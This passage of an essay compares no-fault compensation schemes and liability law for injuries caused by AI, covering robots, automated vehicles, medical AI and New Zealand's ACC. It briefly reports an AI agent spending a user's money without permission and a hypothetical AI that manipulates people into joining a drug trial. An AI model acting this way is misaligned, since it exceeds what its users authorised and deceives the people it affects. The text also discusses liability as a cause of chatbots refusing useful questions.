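The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. According to DGUV's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a trend report from August 2024, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning will need certification by an independent test body. It isn't clear whether that phrase covers a model that stopped learning before the machine was sold. The report also warned that there were no recognised technical standards for these tests and no settled way to accredit the test bodies.

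The EU AI Act overlaps with this regulation. Beckers explains that the Act, as it stood in 2025, automatically classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine and the machine needed an independent assessment. The manufacturer would then have to comply with both laws, including the AI Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so that description of how the two laws fit together can no longer be relied on. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For at least eighteen months, machine makers will have to follow the new Machinery Regulation but not yet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

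German insurers could use that time to publish advice on AI cameras and robot updates, which does not need the ministry's approval. Insurers may make binding rules only where state law leaves a gap, so such rules will be harder to justify as EU law covers more of the design of AI machines. The largest gaps are likely to remain in how employers use AI, such as using software to set the pace of warehouse work.

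## The case for no-fault compensation of AI injuries beyond work

A German accident insurer can order a warehouse to keep its robots away from staff, but it owes nothing to a shopper hit by a robot on the pavement outside. The parking attendant in Arizona was on duty when a delivery robot knocked her down, and people injured on duty can normally claim workers' compensation. If she had been off duty, she could only have sued.

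Suppose a delivery robot reverses into an American shopper and breaks her hip. Her hospital bill is $60,000, she misses twenty weeks of work at $1,000 a week, and nobody can explain why the robot reversed. To get compensation from the robot's maker or operator, she generally has to prove that the robot was defective or that someone was careless, much as an injured factory worker around 1900 had to prove negligence. Several legal scholars propose treating AI injuries more like work injuries, so that she wouldn't have to prove either.

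### Logue's federal statute

The law professor Kyle Logue offers the plan closest to workers' compensation. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes a federal statute under which manufacturers and deployers would have to pay whenever the use of an AI system physically injured someone, even if nobody was at fault. Self-driving cars, medical AI and robots would all come under the statute. Administrators would decide claims instead of juries, and a schedule would set the benefits. Injured people would lose the right to sue under state law for any harm the statute covers. Unlike workers' compensation, which pays little or nothing for non-financial losses such as pain, the schedule would include them.

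Making a business pay for every injury that its activity causes is called enterprise liability. Logue supports it only if three conditions hold.

The business must be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", meaning that it can prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else and will respond if it has to pay for them. The robot company can slow its robots down or add a rear sensor, whereas the shopper could avoid the robot only by staying off the pavement.

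The case assumes, on the other hand, that injury costs don't deter consumers. Logue argues that consumers misjudge risks, and that health and disability insurers make the problem worse by charging them the same premium whatever products they use. Suppose one household robot costs $1,000 and causes an average of $50 in injuries over its life, while a rival costs $900 and causes $250. If a health insurer pays for the injuries, the buyer saves $100 by choosing the more dangerous robot. If each maker had to pay for its robot's injuries and added the cost to the price, the safer robot would cost $1,050 and the rival $1,150. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that people would then pay for duplicate insurance.

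The shopper didn't buy the robot, so she had no chance to choose a safer one. Under Logue's statute, the people who order deliveries would pay for her hip injury through slightly higher fees.

Finally, the risk that remains after reasonable precautions must be insurable. Broken hips happen to different people at different times, so a robot company can predict roughly how many it will have to pay for and spread the cost over all its deliveries.

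Financial advice does not meet this last condition. Suppose an AI adviser tells 100,000 clients to put $50,000 each into a broad share fund, and the market falls by 30 percent. The clients lose $1.5 billion at once, although the advice may have been sensible. Enterprise liability would make the adviser insure its clients against market losses. Logue would instead hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and make them strictly liable if they carry out a transaction wrongly.

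Some financial harm doesn't depend on the market, though. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) suggests a no-fault pilot for unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Such losses could well be insurable, so Logue's reason for excluding investment losses doesn't rule out Haykel's pilot.

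Logue made a similar proposal for cars in 2019, published by the Cato Institute. Carmakers would pay for every crash that "arose out of the use of" their new vehicles, even if a human was driving. If self-driving cars had fewer crashes, they would become cheaper than other cars, and people would switch to them sooner. A statute limited to AI would lose this advantage, because the price of a self-driving van would include the cost of all its injuries while the price of an ordinary van would not. Logue's three conditions aren't specific to AI, so they could justify covering ordinary vans too.

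### Automated vehicles

Abraham and Rabin have worked out the practical details more fully, but only for highly automated vehicles. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose a federal fund that vehicle makers would pay for. It would compensate passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle. They suggest these benefits:

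- medical costs without an upper limit, apart from small charges to the patient
- lost wages up to $1 million
- up to $500,000 for listed injuries that are permanent or long-term
- up to $1 million for the heirs of someone who dies

If an automated van had hit the shopper, she might pay $1,000 of her hospital bill herself and would recover all $20,000 of her lost wages. An Ohio worker who missed the same amount of work would get about $14,000 in wage benefits.

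This plan's best feature is that payment depends on the kind of vehicle, not on what its software did, so the fund would pay even if the brakes had failed. Abraham and Rabin leave out vehicles whose human driver must take over on request, because someone would otherwise have to work out who was in control in each crash.

Abraham and Rabin are less consistent about careless victims. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of the van would get nothing, because they think such an injury wouldn't arise out of the vehicle's operation. Workers' compensation would normally pay a warehouse picker who did the same thing. The exception brings back arguments about fault, although they expect it to apply rarely.

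Their fund would also change who pays for some work injuries. If the van hit a courier during a shift, the fund would be the primary source of compensation, and a workers' compensation insurer that had already paid could reclaim the money from it. The van's maker would bear the cost, and the insurer would not have to prove a defect.

Makers' contributions would at first depend on market share, then on experience rating once there was enough data. Injured people would file claims through the vehicle owner's insurer, which would earn a commission, as private insurers do for federal flood insurance in the United States. An administrative judge would decide disputes, mostly from written submissions. Victims could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows it, and sue outsiders such as a hacker who caused a crash.

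The scheme would start only when a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated, which in the United States means about 70 million of more than 280 million. Until then, someone hit by a robotaxi would still have to sue. Abraham and Rabin think existing law can cope while such vehicles are rare, but a software defect is just as hard for a victim to prove then as it is later.

The fund would probably spend less on lawyers than lawsuits require, though perhaps not far less. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that injured people received only 52 percent of the money spent on car accident lawsuits. But a later RAND study estimated that pure no-fault insurance would reduce transaction costs only from 33 to 26 percent. Both studies concern ordinary car accidents, and the savings could be larger for AI injuries, where a lawsuit may need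 software experts.

Abraham has not extended this plan to AI in general. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) proposes different approaches within tort law for different AI harms.

### The vaccine model

Other scholars start from the American programme for vaccine injuries. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Haykel reports that the programme has paid out more than $4 billion.

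A claimant doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the programme presumes that the shot caused it. For injuries outside the table, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. Claimants must go through the programme before suing the manufacturer, but they can reject its decision and sue on limited grounds.

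The programme has not eliminated disputes. Abraham and Rabin note that it has been hard to determine which injuries the programme should cover, and that no-fault schemes can become adversarial.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, would apply the vaccine model to regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules so that selected firms can test a new product in the real world under supervision. Tran wants a state-backed fund to compensate people whom these tests harm, for four reasons:

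- The state designs and supervises the tests, so it shares responsibility for the risk.
- Victims may be unable to prove how an opaque system harmed them.
- Small firms, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.
- People may trust the tests more if they know they can get compensation.

The argument about the state's role is the most persuasive. A city that relaxes its rules to let a company test delivery robots exposes the shopper to a risk she didn't choose. This argument weakens once the trial ends and the company operates under the normal rules. The worry about small firms could justify compulsory insurance just as well as a public fund.

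The American vaccine programme is funded by a tax on vaccines, so it also gives limited support for using public money. Tran does not settle how the state and industry would share the cost, or whether victims could still sue.

If firms could choose whether to join a fund, the safest ones might stay out. Suppose ten robot makers of equal size join a scheme that charges them all the same. Nine each cause $1 million in injuries a year, and the tenth causes $11 million. Each would pay $2 million a year, so the nine safer firms would save money by leaving. Abraham and Rabin also worry that a carmaker facing many lawsuits over a bad design might join a no-fault scheme instead of fixing the car. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem, but it still has to set its charges. Haykel thinks the lack of data on AI injuries is a serious obstacle and suggests a federal incident reporting programme and small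 pilot schemes.

Unlike vaccine makers in the 1980s, AI developers are not abandoning the market. Abraham and Rabin expect automated vehicles to be profitable enough that paying for injuries won't deter manufacturers. The case for an AI fund therefore has to rest mainly on the needs of victims, not on keeping the product available.

### Medical AI

An error by medical AI is harder to compensate than a collision, because the patient was usually already ill. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) discusses AI systems that advise doctors. In its hypothetical example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department has to use a tool that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The tool gives a 76 percent chance that a patient's chest pain comes from one condition, and it recommends a treatment. The patient has a rarer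 condition, which makes that treatment very risky.

The patient could sue the doctor, but the doctor had good reasons to follow the AI's advice. As AI tools improve, they should harm fewer patients, but the patients who are harmed will find it harder to prove that a doctor was negligent.

Suing the developer isn't much easier. Two tools might each detect 97 out of 100 cases of a cancer but miss different patients, so one might catch a case that the other missed even though neither is worse overall. The EU's new product liability rules make a defect easier to prove, but a tool that misses three cases in a hundred may not be defective.

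Instead of these inquiries, Holm and colleagues would ask only whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. If it was both, a fund would compensate the patient. The state, AI developers or both could pay for the fund, which could then recover money from a developer whose design had caused the harm. Accident insurers already have similar recourse after a work injury.

A fund limited to AI errors, however, would have to determine whether the AI made an error. A patient might not know that the hospital had used AI. If a doctor made the same mistake without software, the patient would still have to sue. Holm and colleagues think an AI fund could eventually lead to no-fault compensation for all medical errors, which would end this unequal treatment.

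In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie (2025) also wants a no-fault programme for medical AI but rejects enterprise liability. Sie thinks tort law exists to let the victim of a wrong hold the wrongdoer to account. On this view, if nobody breached a duty to the patient, there was no wrong, and making a company liable would distort tort law. Sie would instead compensate the patient through a separate programme modelled on the one for vaccines.

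Sie also doesn't want fear of liability to discourage people from developing or using medical AI. Logue, by contrast, wants companies to pay for injuries because he thinks this will lead them to make safer products. Both proposals are "no-fault", but they could lead to very different charges. A flat tax on each AI-assisted scan, like the tax on each vaccine dose, would fund compensation for patients but charge careful and careless developers the same amount. Critics who fear a loss of deterrence have a much better argument against a flat tax than against charges based on the injuries each developer's products cause.

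### New Zealand

New Zealand has compensated people for injuries outside work since 1974 without asking who was at fault. The scheme grew out of a 1967 report by a royal commission under Sir Owen Woodhouse. The commission ranked preventing accidents first, rehabilitating people second and compensating them third (St John, *Accounting for ACC*, 2025).

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, covers residents and visitors for injuries at home, at work, on the road and from medical treatment. According to ACC's *Service Agreement 2025 2026*, vehicle owners, employers and workers pay levies, part of which ACC invests to pay for long-term care. General taxation pays for people who don't earn. ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation and normally replaces 80 percent of lost earnings after the first week. The maximum weekly payment rose to NZ$2,466.20 before tax in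 July 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*). The scheme received more than two million claims in 2025, in a country of just over five million people.

In return, people can't sue for compensation for an injury that ACC covers. Community Law's *Overview of the ACC scheme* notes an exception for exemplary damages, which punish particularly blatant and reckless behaviour. The rule also protects foreign manufacturers. vLex's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury* describes a 2016 case against DePuy, which makes artificial joints. The court held that people with ACC cover couldn't claim compensatory damages in New Zealand even though the alleged conduct happened abroad. A foreign robot maker could expect the same result.

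The rules on medical injuries are a useful test of Holm and colleagues' proposal. From 1992 to 2005, patients had to show a medical error. Now they have to show that the treatment caused an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it. Community Law's *Injuries caused by medical treatment* explains that an "ordinary consequence" is one that is more likely than not to happen. So a patient with nerve damage could get cover if the operation damages a nerve in 5 percent of patients, but not if it does so in 60 percent. Holm and colleagues report that the change gave more patients access to compensation but raised the cost.

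ACC also covers harm from a failure to treat someone who needed it. If AI and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, the patient doesn't have to find out which of them should have seen it. She must still show that the delay made her worse, because ACC doesn't cover the cancer itself. *ACC and treatment injuries*, an opinion article in the New Zealand Medical Journal, points out that injured patients must pass several legal tests before they get full cover.

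Hongi's *Accident cover*, a guide to living in New Zealand, lists other large gaps in the scheme: illness, infection, injuries that develop gradually outside work, and most mental injury. If conversations with a chatbot made a teenager depressed, ACC would probably not pay, though the family could try to sue. ACC doesn't compensate purely financial losses either. This is close to the line Logue draws between physical injury and financial loss, except that New Zealand pays whether or not AI was involved.

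Broad cover is expensive. ACC had a deficit of NZ$7.2 billion in 2023/24, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit*. The main cause was an increase of NZ$8.7 billion in the estimated future cost of existing claims, which reached NZ$60.2 billion, or roughly NZ$11,000 per resident. That cost is spread over decades, so the deficit didn't mean ACC was about to run out of cash. ACC blamed court decisions that had widened its cover, rising claims and costs, and poorer rehabilitation results.

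ACC's financial problems have continued. In January 2026, it published a plan to avoid a NZ$26 billion deficit (RNZ, *ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit*, 2026). People with less serious injuries were taking longer to return to work or independence. NZ Treasury's *Interim Financial Statements of the Government of New Zealand* (2026) put the government's deficit for the eleven months to May at NZ$6.8 billion without ACC and NZ$9.5 billion with it.

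A fund for AI injuries alone would cost far less but have some of the same problems. Courts could gradually widen the meaning of "arising out of the use of AI", and people could stay on benefits longer than expected.

### One broken hip under each scheme

The proposals differ most in what triggers payment and who pays. The row for Sie lists the terms of the vaccine programme that Sie uses as a model.

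| Scheme | Who can claim | What triggers payment | Who pays | What it pays | Can victims still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logue | Anyone physically injured | Injury arising out of the use of AI | Manufacturers and deployers | Scheduled sums for financial and non-financial losses | Not under state tort law for covered harms |
| Abraham and Rabin | Passengers, pedestrians and other bystanders | Injury arising out of the operation of a highly automated vehicle | Vehicle makers | Medical costs, wages, lasting injury and death | Only for punitive damages or against outsiders |
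| Tran | People harmed in a regulatory sandbox | Harm from the test | The state, perhaps with industry | No amounts set | Left open |
| Holm and colleagues | Patients | Unexpected harm after a clinician follows wrong AI advice | The state, developers or both | No amounts set | Perhaps, if the clinician was clearly negligent |
| Sie | Patients injured by medical AI | Vaccine model: a listed injury, or proof of causation | Vaccine model: a tax on the product | Vaccine model: medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain | Vaccine model: only after going through the programme, on limited grounds |
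| New Zealand | Everyone, including visitors | Injury from an accident or medical treatment | Vehicle owners, employers, workers and taxpayers | Treatment, rehabilitation and most lost earnings | Only for exemplary damages |

The shopper with the broken hip would have a strong claim under Logue's statute, because she would have to show only that the robot hit her, not why it reversed. But people sometimes steer delivery robots remotely. If someone was steering this one, the company might argue that a human caused the injury and not the AI, and she would then need the robot's logs after all. The statute could prevent this dispute by covering every injury from an AI-equipped robot, whoever was in control, much as Abraham and Rabin's proposal would cover every injury from a qualifying vehicle.

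Abraham and Rabin's fund would probably not pay her. It covers vehicles defined by a standard for motor vehicles on roads, and a small pavement robot is unlikely to qualify. Tran's fund would pay only if the robot was part of an official sandbox. The company's own description of the robot as "in testing" would not be enough.

The medical proposals don't cover the collision. But suppose the hospital's AI overlooks the fracture, the doctor sends her home, and the hip collapses a week later. The medical fund would owe her for the harm the delay caused, and Logue's scheme would owe her for the original break. Someone would have to decide how much of her limp came from the break and how much from the delay. If Logue's statute covered both the robot and the medical AI, she would at least have a single claim, but the two companies would still have to split the cost.

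In New Zealand, ACC would cover the hip and the missed fracture. If she earned NZ$1,000 a week, she would get about NZ$15,200 for her twenty weeks off work. She would get the same cover whether a robot or a bicycle had hit her, or she had tripped.

But the robot company might pay nothing towards her injury. Unless the law treats the robot as a motor vehicle, her compensation would come from the levy on workers' earnings. New Zealand already charges vehicle owners for road injuries, so it could also charge robot operators for the injuries their robots cause on the pavement.

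## The case for keeping AI injuries under liability law

Several legal scholars would leave AI injuries to the courts rather than follow New Zealand in giving up injury lawsuits. They disagree about which rules the courts should apply.

Geistfeld, who drafts the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warns that making companies pay for every injury would be a costly way to insure people. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends ordinary negligence law for the most general AI models. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants developers to face much tougher liability than they do now. Most of their arguments are about competing liability rules, but many also apply to compensation funds.

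Under strict liability, the victim still has to sue, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness, as she would under negligence, and she can recover her full loss. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), strict liability covers defective products and unusual activities that remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

### Paying twice for the same hospital bill

If the shopper has health insurance, her insurer pays the $60,000 hospital bill. Under enterprise liability, the robot company would also buy insurance against that bill and add the cost to its delivery fees. Geistfeld argues that the public then pays for two policies against one injury, and could end up worse off even if the robots became safer.

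Suppose that a million households use delivery robots, which injure 100 people a year, each with a $60,000 hospital bill. At first nobody can prove negligence, so health insurers pay the whole $6 million. With overheads, this adds $7 to each household's yearly premium. Enterprise liability then makes the companies more careful, and injuries fall to 80. Liability insurance costs $1.50 for every dollar it pays out. (All these figures are invented.)

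| Who pays the hospital bills | Injuries a year | Health premium | Added to delivery fees | Total per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurers only | 100 | $7.00 | $0 | $7.00 |
| Health insurers and robot companies | 80 | $5.60 | $7.20 | $12.80 |
| Robot companies only | 80 | $0 | $7.20 | $7.20 |

When both pay, households spend an extra $5.8 million a year to avoid 20 injuries. That is worthwhile only if they value avoiding each broken hip at $290,000 or more, on top of the hospital bill. The second payment goes to the injured people, so it isn't simply wasted, but few people would choose to buy a policy that pays a bill someone else has already paid.

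The last row supports the best reply from supporters of no-fault compensation. If the robot companies pay first and health insurers cut their premiums to match, households spend only 20 cents more than before, and avoiding a broken hip has to be worth only $10,000 to justify the extra spending. Workers' compensation already works much like this, because American health insurance normally excludes work injuries. Outside work, health insurers would first have to find out that a robot caused the injury, and they might keep some of the savings.

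Duplicate cover is also a smaller problem for lost wages, since many people have no insurance against a long absence from work. Logue's statute would also cover pain, which hardly anyone has insurance against. That could mean the statute fills a gap, or that people don't want to pay for such insurance.

### Negligence and general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan focuses mainly on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Their developers receive only part of the benefit the models create. If developers have to pay for all the harm, they may withhold features that do more good than harm.

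Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Its answers are worth $10 million a year to users and their families and earn the developer $1 million, while a few users misuse the information and suffer $3 million in harm. The public gains from this service, but a developer that had to pay the $3 million would make the chatbot refuse such questions. Under negligence law, the developer would pay only if providing the answers in that way had been unreasonable.

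Some supporters of strict liability propose that governments subsidise beneficial AI instead, as Weil (2025) does in *The case for AI liability*. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change which questions the developer wants its chatbot to refuse. The developer would still save $3 million by refusing, however large the grant. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers would help, and that would be very hard to run.

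This is a good argument against a no-fault scheme that covers every injury "arising out of the use of AI", which might include an overdose that followed a correct answer. It is a much weaker argument against covering injuries from delivery robots, because customers pay for most of the benefit they get. Lawmakers could cover machines that hit people and exclude systems that only provide information.

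Ramakrishnan also thinks that scholars exaggerate how hard it is to prove negligence when nobody can explain an AI system's behaviour. Courts decide cases about careless employees without examining their brains. They look at training, supervision and accident rates, and could do the same for AI.

He would make proof easier still with a "behavioural malfunction" rule. If an AI system did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, or clearly violated people's safety expectations, a jury could infer negligence without further evidence. The shopper could probably use this rule, because people don't expect a delivery robot to reverse into them. Unlike with a no-fault fund, though, she would still need a lawyer, and the jury could side with the company.

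Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but doubts that it should cover only injuries from AI.

### Tougher liability for developers

Weil thinks negligence law requires too little of developers. When the driver of an SUV runs someone over, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers similarly narrow questions, such as whether they ran the standard safety tests. A developer whose system passed those tests could owe no damages even if it knew its safeguards might fail.

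He would therefore treat the development of the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and make developers pay for harm however careful they were. Unlike customers, bystanders can't leave a company whose AI harms them. Strict liability also doesn't require lawmakers to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because companies pay according to the harm that actually happens. A no-fault levy based on injuries would share this advantage, but a flat tax would not.

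Ramakrishnan expects courts to be less timid. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could reason the same way about releasing a dangerous model. AI developers have defended themselves by arguing that they took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found none that had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Too few of these cases have reached a verdict to tell whose prediction is right.

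### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Liability works badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. A company that would already lose everything pays nothing more if the disaster is five times worse. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in damage. The table shows what each of the developer's three possible safety programmes would cost it on average, including the risk of losing its assets.

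| Safety programme | Price | Risk of disaster | Average damage to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if the advanced programme is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m |

The basic programme is cheapest for the developer under strict liability, but the advanced programme is cheapest under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care then owes no damages.

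Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this. If a court accepted only that programme as reasonable care, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Society would be far better off with the comprehensive programme, so a stricter court could make the outcome worse.

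Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that a system capable of such deception could have caused a catastrophe.

This works only if near misses are common. Punitive damages could account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there were ten. Courts would also have to put a price on a disaster that never happened, and Weil accepts that they need better methods for this. He would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

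A no-fault scheme with fixed benefits has no equivalent to these punitive awards. Weil also opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that caps liability for American nuclear accidents. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on frontier developers that cause catastrophic harm. Such a law could exist alongside a no-fault fund for injuries such as broken hips.

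Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators must check the most dangerous models before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued that such regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but he changed his position as models with highly dangerous capabilities began to appear.

### Strict liability for personal injury only

Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, propose that England and Wales introduce strict liability for AI that injures or kills people, but not for AI that damages property or causes purely financial loss. They would keep a form of fault liability for harm to privacy, reputation or dignity.

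They single out personal injury because it can ruin someone's life, is much less likely than property damage to be insured, and often comes from risks that people can't easily avoid. Existing law on defective products already treats personal injury strictly, so the change would be modest.

The victim would have to show that the AI was defective, meaning that it failed to do its job properly and that this made harm more likely. She could sue the business that used the AI, the business that supplied it, or both. The shopper would have a strong case, because a delivery robot is supposed to avoid hitting people. A patient might lose if a good diagnostic tool missed her cancer. The business could also use the defence that manufacturers already have for undiscoverable defects.

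Supporters of no-fault compensation can object that this defence fails victims when AI behaves most unexpectedly. Soyer and Tettenborn reply that paying for all harm from any AI decision would be unworkable. Workers' compensation avoids much of that difficulty because it covers work injuries whether or not AI contributed.

Bodily injury may also be easier to insure if it is treated separately from other AI liability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend dividing AI liability into categories like this and expect insurers to meet the demand for cover, as they have for earlier kinds of liability.

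### Capped benefits and immunity

The technician with the burned hand got $50,000 in benefits for an injury that a court valued at $200,000. Suppose a no-fault scheme charged the AI developer $50,000 for each such burn and barred any lawsuit. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $100,000 to prevent one. The technician would bear the other $150,000, so immunity would work like a subsidy from injured people to the developer.

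But developers also pay too little under liability law if most victims never win their cases. If only one in four burned technicians recovers $200,000, the developer pays an average of $50,000 per burn in damages, and the other three technicians get nothing from the developer. The no-fault scheme would give the developer about the same incentive to prevent burns and would pay all four technicians.

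A scheme could also charge developers more than it pays victims. It might collect $200,000 for each burn, pay the technician $50,000 and spend the rest on safety research. Or it could raise the benefits. Developers would resist both options, and the evidence on employers' premiums suggests that higher charges would not necessarily change their behaviour much.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is the best historical test of what liability law can add to workers' compensation, because American insulation workers could claim compensation and also sue manufacturers.

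Workers' compensation handled asbestos disease badly. Asbestos cancers often appear decades after exposure, but some states barred claims if the worker became disabled more than a few years after the last exposure. The schemes also charged the employers that used asbestos, not the companies that made it. A claim depended on whether work had made someone ill, so nobody had much reason to ask what the manufacturers had known.

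Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, sued several manufacturers of asbestos insulation and died before the trial. The jury found that he had been careless too, which defeated his negligence claim, but his strict liability claim succeeded. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973, and thousands of other workers then sued.

In the late 1970s, these suits uncovered letters that industry executives had written in the 1930s. In one, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan told a Johns-Manville lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". These letters helped later victims prove that manufacturers had hidden the danger.

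Johns-Manville's own factory workers had fewer rights because the company was their employer. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let one of them sue for any extra harm caused by the company's alleged concealment of his illness, but left his claim for the original disease within workers' compensation. The company's immunity therefore protected it from lawsuits by the people it had exposed most directly.

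Ramakrishnan notes that courts had to relax the normal rules on proof because a worker who had breathed dust from many companies' products could rarely show which one had caused his cancer. This let victims win compensation, but accepting weaker proof can also mean paying people who aren't ill.

In a 2004 study, Gitlin and colleagues had independent experts re-read 492 chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Experts hired by the claimants' lawyers had found possible asbestos damage in 96 percent of the X-rays, while the independent experts found it in less than 5 percent.

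The litigation was also expensive. Carroll and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002, at a total cost of about $70 billion. Only about 42 percent of that money reached the claimants, and most of the rest went to legal costs. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its injury claims ran so short of money that in 2001 it cut payments to 5 percent of each claim's agreed value.

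Supporters of no-fault compensation can fairly point out that the incriminating letters emerged about forty years after executives wrote them. A safety regulator with the power to demand documents might have found them sooner. But the compensation schemes did not find them, and a scheme that also barred suits against manufacturers would have removed a main reason to look for them.

### Bringing AI companies' records to light

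Lawsuits against AI developers may bring out similar evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Administrators of a no-fault scheme would have little reason to investigate that dispute before paying.

But lawsuits don't always make the answer public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five suits alleging that chatbots had harmed teenagers. Waiting for a trial is also hard on the injured person. Ramakrishnan himself thinks it may be wrong to make someone with a strong claim bear extra legal costs so that the public can learn more.

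Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating their own products, because a developer that looks for harm may create evidence against itself. A developer can also protect itself by publishing a model for anyone to download, because it then has no record of who used the model in an attack. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that this would be enough.

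A no-fault fund could require developers to keep logs and report injuries as a condition of their immunity. It could also keep the right to sue a developer that had hidden a danger, much as German accident insurers can recover their costs from grossly negligent employers. Victims would get paid quickly, and the fund would still have a reason to look for documents showing what the developer knew. The fund's managers would need enough money and independence to bring such cases.

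### What better data could settle

Geistfeld makes different assumptions from Soyer and Tettenborn about how much cover injured people already have. Researchers could follow several hundred people hurt by robots or driverless cars and record who paid for their treatment and lost wages. Michigan and New Jersey let many drivers choose whether their health insurance or car insurance pays first after a crash. Premiums in those states could show whether health insurers charge less when another insurer pays first.

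The same survey could record how many victims recovered anything from the company, how long it took and how much went to lawyers. If only one in ten recovers anything, a no-fault scheme could easily put more pressure on companies than lawsuits do. If most recover nearly their full loss, immunity from lawsuits would be a large subsidy to companies.

It is harder to measure whether liability makes developers withhold useful features, because developers often release the same model everywhere. Researchers could ask chatbots the same medical questions in Europe and the United States, before and after the EU's new product liability rules take effect, and see whether the European versions start refusing more often. Delivery robots are easier to study because companies launch them city by city.

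Weil's proposal depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. Incident reports could show how often near misses occur, but nobody can measure the ratio reliably without catastrophes to count.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about whether someone hurt by a robot should get more help than someone who tripped, and whether a careless company should have to answer to the person it injured.

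## Which AI harms can be pooled

Workers' compensation can spread the cost of injuries over many employers for four reasons. The payers are easy to find because employers have payrolls. The injuries are usually physical, such as a broken wrist, so a doctor can confirm them. They are roughly independent, since one roofer's fall doesn't make a fall across town more likely. The employer who pays can prevent some of the injuries, for instance by fencing off a robot.

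Insurers use longer checklists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against a similar list and found the worst problems in the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and how much less insurers know about the risk than their customers do.

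AI losses don't all need to be pooled together, and a fund for robot injuries alone would have a much narrower range of claim sizes than one that also covered generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper, gives examples of generative AI losses from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.

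### One faulty update

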